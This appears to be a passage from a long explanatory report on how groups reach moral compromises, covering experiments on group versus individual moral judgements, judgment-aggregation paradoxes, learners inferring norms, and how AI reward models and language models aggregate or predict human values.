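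Anxiety fell after the group discussion, as the hypothesis predicts, but it fell again by about as much during the final private ratings. If being calmer made people more utilitarian, those final ratings should have been the most utilitarian, but they weren't. People may have relaxed because they were getting used to the task. A comparison group that rated the stories alone three times would have been useful.

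Keshmirian leaves open whether members' values shifted for a few minutes or whether they accepted a compromise. If they compromised, each member could have mistaken the others' agreement to a rating for their sincere opinion, which is how pluralistic ignorance begins. The researchers could have checked for this by asking members to guess the others' final private ratings.

Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, found a similar shift when 221 participants decided on ten dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups. Groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less utilitarian than their most utilitarian member. The members' average predicted the group's choices, and groups whose members differed more made fewer utilitarian choices.

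Minorities influenced these groups' choices, but majorities had no significant effect. A minority that dissented over ideas made its group's choices more utilitarian, while one that deviated from the group's norms made them less so. The choices therefore depended partly on how the minority disagreed, as well as on its size. Curseu and colleagues did not question members alone afterwards, so they could not tell whether the dissenters had changed anyone's mind.

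### Less utilitarian groups in China

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) have since looked for the same shift in groups of language models (*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*). The shift may not be general even among humans. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited 84 Chinese adolescents aged 12 to 16 and 99 adults aged 18 to 26, in groups of three who already knew each other (*Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making*). Participants first decided privately whether they would pull the lever and whether they would push the man off the footbridge in the two trolley problems described earlier. Each group then discussed each dilemma by video call, without the experimenter, until they agreed.

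Adolescents made much the same choices in groups as alone. Adults were less willing to act in groups, although in the lever dilemma the change was not quite statistically significant. In the footbridge dilemma, 24 of the 99 adults would have pushed the man when deciding alone, but only one three-person group would have.

Majority rule explains much of this. The table compares the number of groups that chose to act with the number expected if groups had formed at random and each had followed its majority.

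| Participants and dilemma | Chose to act when alone | Groups that chose to act | Expected under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, lever | 77% | 22 of 26 | 23 |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 55% | 17 of 28 | 16 |
| Adults, lever | 45% | 11 of 31 | 13 |
| Adults, footbridge | 24% | 1 of 33 | 5 |

Jiang and colleagues reject the majority as an explanation because adults had no clear preference in the lever dilemma but still moved towards inaction. However, the difference between 11 groups and 13 is small enough to be chance. Their basic tests also counted each member's answer separately, even though the three members of a group had to agree, so they overstate the evidence from the groups. Only the adults' decisions in the footbridge dilemma clearly need a further explanation. That need is greater if friends tend to think alike, because people who would push the man would then have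 been grouped together more often and won more of the decisions.

When groups refused to push someone in the footbridge dilemma, the adults' most common reason was that the five people were to blame for standing on the track, followed by the legal trouble that pushing would bring. Only two of the 46 reasons the researchers recorded involved a moral principle such as not killing, so although these groups were less utilitarian, it would be misleading to call them more deontological.

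Participants did not choose alone again after the discussion, so the closest evidence of whether they changed their minds is how moral they rated each decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 22 adults who switched from pushing the man to not pushing him rated their group's refusal 1.64 points higher than their own earlier choice, which suggests that they had not given in resentfully. But adults who chose to push rated that choice only 2.46 on average. Many may have already thought that pushing was the less moral option, in which case their friends had little need to change their moral views.

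### What could explain the opposite results

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because participants answered different questions. People in Munich judged what a character had done, whereas those in China decided what they would do themselves. Someone who imagines pushing a man to his death may worry about the police, unlike someone judging a fictional journalist. But Curseu and colleagues also asked people to decide, and their groups became more utilitarian, so the form of the question is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

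Shared responsibility does not explain much either, because researchers have used it to account for both results. In the Munich study, it was thought to make people more comfortable breaking a norm. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it made adults more willing to do nothing, like bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Both effects are plausible, so researchers need to specify in advance whether people will feel less responsible for acting or for failing to act.

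The starting points also differed. Chinese adults leaned against acting, strongly so in the footbridge dilemma, and a process that amplifies the majority view would make them lean further. In Munich, the first ratings were almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so the same process would have pushed some verdicts up and others down without changing the average much. Amplification can therefore account for much of the fall in China but not for the rise in Munich.

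The rise may have more to do with what the Munich participants rated. In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, a conference talk about two preregistered studies, Germar describes asking people to rate how acceptable each of the two options in ten dilemmas was and how far morality required it. They did this first alone, then in groups and then alone again. Groups did not favour the utilitarian option more than individuals had. They rated both options as more acceptable but less strongly required, as if they had looked for the least that everyone could agree on.

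A meeting in the village might decide that killing the herd and sparing it are both defensible, and raise its rating of each option from 4 to 4.5. Researchers who asked only about the killing would then report a utilitarian shift, even though the villagers had become more tolerant of both options. The Munich researchers asked only about the utilitarian option, so Germar's finding could explain their result. It explains Curseu and colleagues' result less well if their participants had to choose one option over the other.

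*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a later preprint, used a computational model to examine why groups might seem more utilitarian. They could care more about consequences, care less about norms, or be less reluctant to act. Separating these explanations requires some dilemmas in which acting does more harm than good, and some in which a norm requires action instead of forbidding it. A person who approves of acting in every case prefers action, while one who approves only when it does more good than harm is responding to consequences. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to norms and no more willing to act. This is evidence against the stress hypothesis, which implies that norms should have less influence in a group. It also conflicts with Germar's result, because people who had only become more tolerant should not have paid more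 attention to consequences.

The evidence on persuasion is also mixed. In Germar's studies, the groups' verdicts moved towards their majorities and changed what members later said in private. In the Munich experiments, members returned to their first answers in one and may have returned only partway in the other. A three-minute discussion may be too short to change many minds. To find out why the results differ, researchers could randomly assign friends and strangers from one population to judge or to decide, have them rate both options, and question them alone a few weeks later.

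### Conformity without discussion

A discussion combines arguments with social pressure. Conformity experiments remove the arguments by telling participants only what others think. Keshmirian describes one by Kundu and Cummins (2013), who used a method similar to the psychologist Solomon Asch's. In Asch's experiments, people posing as participants gave obviously wrong answers aloud to see whether the real participant would follow them. Kundu and Cummins found that people conformed to the majority when judging both permissible and impermissible acts.

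In an experiment by Bostyn and Roets (2017), participants judged dilemmas while seeing what percentage of other people favoured each option. Those who saw a deontological majority answered differently from a control group that saw no percentages, but those who saw a utilitarian majority did not. This asymmetry fits how readily Chinese adults abandoned the option of pushing the man off the footbridge. But conformity alone should make groups less utilitarian overall, so something else must have raised the ratings in Munich.

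Both experiments recorded what people said while they knew the majority's view, so they don't show what people would have said later on their own. Two other studies that Keshmirian discusses had different results on this point. Cornwell and colleagues (2019) found that people who conformed to a publicly announced majority generally changed their private attitudes too. Rom and Conway (2018) found that people adjusted their public answers, but not their private ones, to suit the presumed views of someone evaluating them. The results may be compatible, because a majority's opinion is some evidence about what is right, whereas one evaluator's preference mainly shows what would please that person. Whether group pressure can lastingly change moral beliefs is still an open question in a planned series of six studies described by NCN, the Polish research funder.

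### Agreement on contested questions

Groups in the trolley experiments had to agree, whereas Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied when groups can agree at all. In two large experiments, people rated how acceptable certain acts were, then tried to settle on a common rating in groups of three. Two of the researchers, Mariano Sigman and Dan Ariely, describe the procedure in a TED talk. Members of a conference audience judged, for example, whether one may shut down an artificial intelligence despite its feelings, or select an embryo's genes for cosmetic reasons. They then had two minutes to debate. People sitting near each other often held opposite views, yet many groups reached a consensus, including some whose members had started at opposite extremes.

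The groups that succeeded often had members who were unsure of their extreme views and a third member who was confident in a moderate one. Navajas and colleagues call these confident moderates "confident grays" and found that they had the most influence on the group's rating. In the village, this might be a respected neighbour who firmly believes that the meeting should kill half the herd, while one person leans towards killing all of it and another towards killing none, but neither is sure.

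Navajas and colleagues interpret this as mediation. It differs from majority rule because the moderate may be outnumbered, and from persuasion by the best argument because the moderate may succeed just by proposing a figure the others can accept. The researchers inferred this from the mix of people each group happened to have. A firmer test would randomly assign confident moderates to some groups, because people in groups that agree may differ in other ways, such as being more patient. An agreed rating also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Two people who hold extreme views but are unsure of them may settle for 5 out of 10 because they have ten seconds left and the answer has no consequences.

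People seem to underestimate how often such agreement is possible. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, asked pairs to discuss face to face how right or wrong something was and to try to agree. Other participants only imagined doing so. The real pairs agreed more often than the imagined ones. People may therefore avoid a conversation because, like the Saudi men, they are too pessimistic about the other person, although here they misjudge how the conversation would go rather than what the other person believes.

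### From the laboratory to lasting groups

The meeting about the diseased herd would differ from all these experiments. The household that stands to lose its cattle would be in the room, perhaps with two brothers and several people who owe it favours. Everyone else would have animals at risk. Afterwards, the villagers would have to live with each other and with the precedent they had set. In the laboratory, the victims are fictional and participants neither gain nor lose by the verdict. The Chinese groups of friends were the most like a lasting group, but they had no shared stake in what happened to the trolley.

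Theories about how norms evolved do not clearly predict whether a group will be more or less utilitarian than its members. Cultural group selection could favour villages that sacrifice one herd to save the rest, or villages that attract families because no household there fears that its neighbours will ruin it. If moral judgement is for choosing sides, villagers should look for whichever verdict most others will support, utilitarian or not. Partner choice gives people a reason to seem unwilling to sacrifice their friends, which fits the results for the Chinese adults, but also a reason to seem competent in a crisis.

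These theories do make predictions about other features of the decision. If rules favour the strong, the meeting should be quicker to kill a poor household's herd than the largest landowner's. If people are looking for a fair bargain, they should become much more willing to kill the herd once the other 29 households offer to replace the cattle. A trolley problem cannot test the effect of compensation, because nobody can repay the man on the footbridge.

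Existing farming or housing cooperatives could provide better tests. Researchers could give members a real decision about money and randomly vary who would bear the loss and whether the others could compensate that person. They could also hold secret ballots before the group met to decide and again a month later. If the second ballot matched the first, the group would have reached a compromise without changing its members' personal norms.

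## Can one learner's values represent a group's compromise?

A group can agree on a decision while its members privately keep their own views, so one member's opinion may be a poor guide to what the group decided. Yet people often treat someone who grew up in a community as if she could speak for its values. A fishing village might send one young woman to the district council, for example, and trust her to vote as the village would. The argument for trusting her has three premises:

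1. A group's norms embody a compromise among its members.
2. A learner raised in the group acquires those norms.
3. She holds what she has acquired as a value.

From these it seems to follow that her values represent the group's compromise.

A *compromise* is an arrangement that the parties accept even though it is not every party's first choice. In a weak sense, her values represent the compromise if they match it as it stands today. The village needs a delegate whose values would also change when the compromise would, because the council will raise matters that the village has never discussed.

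### Which arrangement is the compromise?

Not every norm is a compromise. Powerful people can impose a rule, and a village can keep one that most households privately reject. In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, P. F. Strawson (1961) points out that the people who back a society's demands with approval and penalties may be only its dominant sub-group. He doubts that someone outside that sub-group is morally obliged to obey rules that do nothing to protect her interests, even if she has to obey them. He thinks a society comes closer to a shared morality when even masters acknowledge duties to their slaves. But slaves who benefit from such duties have not agreed to the arrangement, and most would presumably refuse it if they could.

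Even when everyone has a say, more than one arrangement may count as "the compromise". Suppose the village's five households have to decide what percentage of each catch to share. Household A wants to share 10%, B 20%, C 30%, D 60% and E 80%. Let each household's benefit be 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the share it wants and the share they agree on. If they agree on 40%, A's benefit is 70 and E's is 60.

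A group's members need an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns their individual judgements into one. They could average their preferences, vote, or bargain. If they bargain to the Nash solution, the result also depends on what each member would get without an agreement.

| Procedure | Share of the catch |
|---|---|
| Average of the five | 40% |
| Majority vote (the median) | 30% |
| Bargain, every outside option worth 40 | about 39% |
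| Bargain, A's outside option worth 70 and the others' 40 | 30% |
| Bargain, A's outside option worth 80 and the others' 40 | about 25% |

Majority voting leads to 30% because A, B and C prefer it to anything higher, while C, D and E prefer it to anything lower. If A's outside option is worth 80, A will accept at most 30% and E will accept no less than 20%, so any agreement has to lie between 20% and 30%. The average, 40%, would then not be a compromise, because A would leave.

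Defining the compromise as whichever share the village adopted identifies the rule but leaves open what it represents. A village that shares 30% may have chosen that share by vote, or it may have bargained with A when A's outside option was worth 70. An observer could not tell which from the rule alone.

### When majority verdicts conflict

A group that makes many rules can reach inconsistent verdicts even when each member's views are consistent. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give the example of three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

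| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the three reasons for giving up the pay rise, but nobody wants to give it up. Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts with several judges and called it the *doctrinal paradox*. The employees could let their votes on the three reasons decide, but then the company would give up the pay rise against everyone's wishes. They could instead vote directly on the pay rise, but then the company would keep it despite having accepted the reasons for giving it up.

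Conflicts can also build up over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes by majority in January to promise tax cuts and in June to promise more defence spending. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently choose. A village that adopts its customs one at a time over generations could have the same problem without anyone noticing.

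Other voting rules don't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of verdicts if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives all members equal influence and treats every proposition in the same way. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) surveys the theorems that followed. Roughly, the central one is that if a group decides each of several closely linked questions only by its members' answers to that question, and adopts any answer they all give, its verdicts are guaranteed to be consistent only if one member decides everything. A learner who matched those verdicts would then represent that member's views rather than a compromise.

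Some groups can avoid this because their members disagree in an orderly way. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that majority voting is consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The employees cannot be lined up this way. Employee 2 alone denies that the danger is serious, so he would have to stand at one end. For similar reasons, employees 1 and 3 would each have to stand at an end too, but a line has only two ends. A village might meet this condition if all its quarrels divide rich from poor, but probably not if it also divides by religion and age.

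A newcomer to the company who adopted all four majority verdicts would have inconsistent beliefs. She could restore consistency by dropping one, but she would then disagree with the group, and she could not work out from the votes which one to drop.

### What a learner can infer from other people

Children mostly see individual people make particular choices, and rarely hear a full statement of their community's morals. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a computational model of how a child could form general moral views from such scattered evidence.

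In the model, a person's moral view is a set of weights on six principles: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for everyone, for people with whom one exchanges favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community. The weight that person *i* gives to the welfare of person *j* is

*α*<sub>ij</sub> = *φ*<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>p</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup> *f*<sup>p</sup>(*i*, *j*).

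Here *f*<sup>p</sup> is 1 if the relationship in principle *p* holds between them and 0 otherwise, *w*<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup> is the weight *i* gives that principle, and *φ*<sub>ij</sub> is any personal attachment, such as love.

Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.25 to her kin, 0.15 to her group and 0.1 to everyone. She then counts the welfare of a cousin in her group at 0.5 of her own (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1), a neighbour's at 0.25 (0.15 + 0.1) and a stranger's at 0.1. She would usually give up 4 units of welfare so that her cousin gains 10, because she counts that gain as 5. She would not usually do so for a neighbour, whose gain she would count as only 2.5.

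A learner infers people's values from their actions. If she sees the woman help a cousin but not a neighbour, she infers that the woman gives weight to kinship, and can predict how the woman would treat a newly arrived cousin. The learner also assumes that members of a group resemble one another, with weights that vary around a group average, so she can learn something about each member from how the others act.

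Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this with a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly saw her own family and group. She quickly formed accurate estimates of their weights but remained very unsure about the other group's. If the two groups had reached a compromise, she would have known only one side of it well.

The group average is called a moral norm in the model, but in this report's terms it is an average of personal norms, because the members don't reach an agreement and no sanctions are attached to the average. The learner's values also come from averaging. She adjusts her weights to bring them close to those of the people she values, and pays more attention to people she values more. If how much she values each person stays fixed, her best choice is a weighted average of their weights.

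Suppose the children of the five fishing households form their views about sharing in the same way, and each child gives her parents' view as much weight as the other four households' views combined. A's child would settle on 28.75% and E's on 55%, although the five children's average would still be 40%. Whichever child the village sent to the council would lean towards her own parents' view. A child who weighted all five households equally would arrive at 40%, but if the village had voted, its rule would be 30%. Similarly, in the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to the person who raised them adopted that person's values, and those with a weak attachment ended up near the group's average.

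It may also be unclear which group's norms a learner has acquired. In *The Diversity of Norm Psychologies*, Davies describes a survey in which people imagined that a friend had hit a pedestrian while driving well over the speed limit, and that the friend's lawyer wanted them to testify that he was within it. More than 90% of people in Canada, Switzerland and the United States said they would refuse, compared with around a third in South Korea, Russia and Venezuela. In Italy, 43% said they would refuse, so an Italian child would probably know people of both kinds. Davies calls people whose own norms are fragmented "normatively disunified". For example, a girl might learn loyalty at home and impartiality at school, and apply each where she learned it without working out a compromise between them.

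### Why obedience is weak evidence of conviction

For simplicity, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that people do not consider the future repercussions of their actions. The learner can therefore interpret giving up food for a neighbour as concern for that neighbour. In a real village, household B might share 30% of its catch because it thinks this is right, because it fears that the others would cut its nets, or because it wants a good reputation with future partners.

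The same is true of cooperation that benefits everyone. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus discusses a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all take part, although each could catch a hare alone. Once they expect one another to turn up, self-interest is enough reason to join the hunt. A moral rule might still help them keep cooperating when somebody makes a mistake or has doubts. But a child who watches them leave at dawn sees the same thing whether or not they have such a rule.

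Seeing more public landings would not help her work out why B shares. Suppose she thinks conviction, fear and strategy are equally likely, and each would lead B to share 90% of the time when others are watching. After a thousand public landings, each explanation would still have a one-third probability. She would learn much more from an unwatched landing, though people rarely see what others do in secret. If a convinced household shares 90% of the time when nobody is looking and the other two kinds share 10% of the time, seeing B share once in secret raises the probability of conviction to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 82%.

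A similar problem arises even when people act sincerely. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a woman who helps a few members of another group may care about everyone equally, or may strongly favour her own group and happen to have a few friends outside it. Observers may be unable to tell which is true, and she may not be sure herself.

Strawson gives a reason why a learner can more confidently assume that most people sincerely acknowledge some obligations. He imagines a man who sees that he gains from his society's moral demands but meets them only when doing so benefits him. The man could succeed if he were subtle enough, but he would have to be a constant hypocrite, which few people can manage. Strawson also argues that if most people were like this man, there would be no system of moral demands to exploit.

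However, the learner cannot tell from this argument which norms the village sincerely holds. A village could sincerely condemn theft and violence but obey its rule about the catch only out of fear. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2022) adds that people can internalise norms they mistakenly believe to be their community's, so the learner might be the only person in the village who believes in the rule.

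### Believing in a rule and accepting a settlement

Suppose, though, that A's daughter has learned the village's rule correctly. She may have at least three attitudes towards it. She may believe that 30% is the right share, merely know that the village expects it, or agree with her parents that 10% would be right but accept 30% as a fair settlement with neighbours who disagree. She would share 30% of her catch in each case, but would act differently in other circumstances depending on her attitude.

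| Her attitude | If she fished alone with strangers who had no rule | If D decided that 20% was right | If the village voted for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes that 30% is right | She would propose 30% | She would see no reason to change the rule | She would think the new rule wrong |
| She only knows that the rule is 30% | She would propose whatever suited her | She would wait to see whether the rule changed | She would note the new rule |
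| She accepts 30% as a fair settlement | She would propose 10%, then look for terms that all could accept | She would expect the village to reconsider | She would accept it if the vote was fair |

Someone can know a group's rules without caring about them. Bostrom compares moral knowledge to an internal model that people use to predict when others would be angry with them. He speculates that psychopaths may have a more or less normal ability to predict such reactions but lack the motivation that usually goes with it. A delegate like this could report the village's rules accurately without holding them as her own values.

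Accepting a settlement is harder to describe because it combines commitment with disagreement. Strawson allows that someone may genuinely acknowledge other people's claims "with the strongest desire that the system should be different". He distinguishes the demands a society makes on its members from the ideals individuals want to live by, such as honour, religious devotion, solitude or service to others. A society can ask everyone to be honest and help people in need without asking them all to admire the same kind of life.

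Some ideals cannot be averaged. Strawson's example is an encounter between the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the novelist D. H. Lawrence, who tried and failed to sympathise with each other's view of life. An onlooker might feel that Russell spoke for civilisation and Lawrence for life, and that both told the truth. Strawson thinks it absurd to hope to reconcile the two views, but not to want both to exist. A learner who blended them into a moderate position would lose what made either man worth listening to. The two could still have agreed on rules for sharing a house, but those rules would reveal little about what either man valued.

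Gaus (2018), in *Self-organizing moral systems*, similarly distinguishes between two ways of reasoning about justice. A person can ask what everyone ought to do, or how people who answer that question differently can find rules to share. Social contract theorists have mostly tried to answer the second question with a single plan for everyone. Gaus objects that people also disagree about how far justice requires them to give way. Household B might accept any share up to 60% for the sake of a common rule, while D might prefer having no common rule to one below 50%. A philosopher who decides in advance how accommodating both should be is already taking a side in that disagreement.

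Gaus instead uses computer models in which each individual acts on her own view of justice, including her view of how much reconciliation matters, and responds to what others decide. He finds that a more diverse population can sometimes agree more easily. A simpler example shows how this might happen. Suppose ten households would each adopt a new rule once enough others had. If each waits for three others, none will start. But if the first household needs no others, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine, then all ten will eventually adopt the rule, one after another.

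At that point, all the households obey the same rule, but their commitment to it varies widely. The first household would keep following the rule even if no other did, while the last would abandon it if any other household did. A child who came to believe in the rule would not know about these differences, so a council that asked her how firmly her village supported it would not learn about them either.

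Over time, a settlement may become a real value for the learner. Bostrom suggests that people may come to value for its own sake something that reliably brought them rewards. But if she believes that 30% is simply right, she no longer regards it as a compromise, and she may see a neighbour who wants to reopen the question as selfish rather than as a party to the deal.

### Whether a value records whose claims were traded

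The learner can believe in the 30% rule without knowing how to revise it. Suppose A could do well outside the village because a trader bought its fish. If the trader stops coming, A's outside option falls from 70 to 40. If the village reached 30% by voting, the rule should stand, because nobody has changed their mind about the right share. If it reached 30% by bargaining, the same households would now settle on about 39%. To decide whether to change the rule, she would need information that the 30% figure doesn't contain: how the village chose the rule, what each household wanted and what each could have done without the others.

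The same gap appears when people apply a rule to cases that its makers never considered. Bostrom's example is a group that adopts the norm "Help anyone in need!", which at first benefits the group. Later the group encounters large numbers of outsiders whom its members could each help with little sacrifice. A learner who values helping will probably think that the norm covers the outsiders. But the people who agreed to it had exchanged promises only with one another, and some might not have agreed if they had foreseen this contact with outsiders. The learner may be right about morality, but her reading of the norm no longer matches what the group agreed to.

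Learned values often change for reasons unrelated to any bargain between people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model people as revising their principles to fit their attachments. They illustrate this with Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a white boy who grows up among slaveholders and becomes fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck's feelings conflict with the principle that only white people count, so he revises the principle, and few readers would want him to have kept to his town's values instead.

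Simulations suggest that such changes can spread quickly. When a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, concern for everyone outweighed loyalty to kin and group after about three generations. When people formed attachments mostly to those they already met often, this took about ten generations. It hardly happened when people felt no need to make their principles consistent with their attachments. So even if one generation's values match its group's compromise, the next generation's may not, although nobody has renegotiated it.

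A dissenter may sometimes represent her group better than its current rule does. Bostrom defines a society's moral norms as the patterns of praise and blame that its members would show if somebody corrected their obvious errors. Suppose the village bargained and agreed on 30%, and has not heard that the trader has gone. B's daughter has heard, and says the share should now be 39%. If the others would agree once they knew, she is right about the village's own norm by Bostrom's definition, and they are mistaken. But she knows this because she knows about the trader and the households' positions, and she could not have learned it from believing in the old rule.

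One person could know all of this. A good mediator knows who wants what, who can walk away, and who gave up grazing last year in return for a larger share of the fish. She could also care more about the procedure than its result, and believe that the village should share whatever its households would fairly agree to today. Her knowledge of other people would then represent the compromise, whatever she thought about sharing fish.

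The households may disagree about the procedure too. A, B and C prefer voting, which gives 30%, while D and E prefer averaging, which gives 40%. A vote on the procedure would favour voting by three to two, but D and E could reasonably object that deciding this by vote already assumes voting is fair. If A's outside option is worth 80, A has reason to reject both procedures and insist on bargaining. To speak for all five, a delegate would have to know which procedure they accept as fair, and they may never have agreed on one.

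## Machines that learn values from individuals or from groups

A company that trains an AI system for millions of users can't consult them all on every question, so it collects judgements from some people and trains the system to generalise from those judgements. *Alignment* is the task of making AI systems act on an appropriate set of values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) divides this task into a technical problem (how to make a system act on the values its developers intend) and a normative problem (which values those should be). Technical proposals often assume that the values should be human preferences. But people's preferences conflict, so developers also need a way to combine them.

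A company building a chatbot to advise villages on how to share pasture could ask people which of two answers they prefer, ask them what they think others would approve of, or have groups write a statement that all their members accept.

| Training data | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements | What each person prefers or thinks right | How much each person cares, and what they would concede to others |
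| Predictions of approval | What people expect others to approve of | Whether the person or machine making the prediction agrees |
| Agreed statements | Words that the members accepted together | What each member wanted first, and what each could have done without an agreement |

### Pooling separate judgements

By 2023, developers commonly trained chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. The usual reward model gives each answer *a* a single score *u*(*a*), and assumes that people prefer *a* to *b* with probability

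*e*<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> + *e*<sup>*u*(*b*)</sup>).

If two answers have the same score, each wins half the time. If one scores a point higher, it wins about 73% of the time. The formula treats disagreement between raters as random noise around a score they all share.

But raters may disagree because they have different interests or principles. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income. They prove that a reward model trained on such choices ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often.

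Suppose raters compare three ways to divide a pasture: by landholding, in equal shares, or by a mixture of the two. Sixty per cent rank landholding first, then the mixture, then equal shares. The other 40 per cent rank the mixture first, then equal shares, then landholding.

| Division | Against landholding | Against the mixture | Against equal shares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By landholding | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
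| Mixture | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Equal shares | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixture gets the highest score, although most raters prefer landholding to it. The raters made no concessions to reach this result, and the mixture wins only because equal shares was among the options. If the company had asked only about landholding and the mixture, landholding would have won by 60% to 40%. So the company can influence the result by choosing which answers to compare, without changing any ratings.

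Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour landholding falsely say that they prefer equal shares to the mixture, the averages become 60% for landholding, 50% for equal shares and 40% for the mixture, and landholding wins. Social choice theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of misreporting under a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same problem.

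Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it leaves each of the richer 80% worse off by 1 unit and each of the other 20% better off by 20 units. Mentioning the grant would then make users better off by 3.2 units on average, but the reward model learns to leave it out because 80% of users prefer that.

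A reward model can still rank answers by average benefit when raters differ only by random noise that is similar for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone. The average is also not always the better guide, because a few people with extreme preferences can influence it heavily.

One proposal is to train the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. In a test, half the comparisons in the training data recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the comparisons weren't labelled by type. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that gave ranges did so 13% of the time when answers were compared by the bottom of their ranges. On harmless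 prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about an answer, but they can't learn from it who objects or what would satisfy the objectors.

### Driverless cars

Even one person's judgements can conflict. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys that asked Americans what a driverless car should do if it could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

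Participants approved of such cars for other people, but for themselves they preferred a car that would protect its passengers. They were also reluctant to have the government impose the rule. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that if driverless cars are safer overall, a law that discourages buyers could cause more deaths than it prevents.

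A company that trained its cars on these people's moral ratings would build cars that minimise deaths, while one that used their purchases would build cars that protect their passengers. Both kinds of answer can be sincere, because someone can think that every car should minimise deaths and still do better if everyone else's car follows the rule and hers doesn't. To infer what she would accept as a common rule, a machine would also need to know whether she would give up her own protection if everybody else did the same. The responses to the proposed law suggest that many people would hesitate even then.

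### Predicting what others approve of

Developers could try to avoid such conflicts by training a system to predict a community's opinion. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can already do this. The study combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. A sample of 555 Americans had each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average American rating for each scenario, then compared the models' errors with how far each person's ratings were from the average.

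| Model | Average error | People whose ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Rounding the models' estimates to whole numbers, to match the scale people used, barely changed the result. GPT-4.5 still did better than 553 of the 555 people. OpenAI has since retired that model. Its successor, GPT-5, was slightly better at telling which scenarios people found more appropriate, but its estimates were further from their actual ratings.

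The models predicted average opinion well, but comparing them with people is misleading because people gave their own ratings rather than predicting the average. Suppose half the raters give an act 3 and half give it 7. The average is 5, so every rater has an error of 2, even those who know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 has no error, although nobody gave that rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. This is plausible for belching in a lift, but less so where people's own convictions differ from what they think others believe. Strimling and colleagues recommend that future studies give people and models the same task.

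The models also made similar mistakes. For example, three of the four greatly underestimated how appropriate people find reading in church, perhaps because they didn't account for people reading hymns and prayers there. The errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. Averaging several models' answers would therefore remove only some of the error. All the scenarios concerned everyday manners in the United States, so the results don't show whether the models could predict opinion elsewhere or on divisive moral questions.

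A system can predict a norm well without following it. A developer could use the same predictions to build a tactful assistant or one that provokes people as effectively as possible, so further training has to determine how the system uses them. Under pluralistic ignorance, a model that learned from members' public writing might also overestimate support for a norm, as the community's members do.

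### Statements that a group has agreed on

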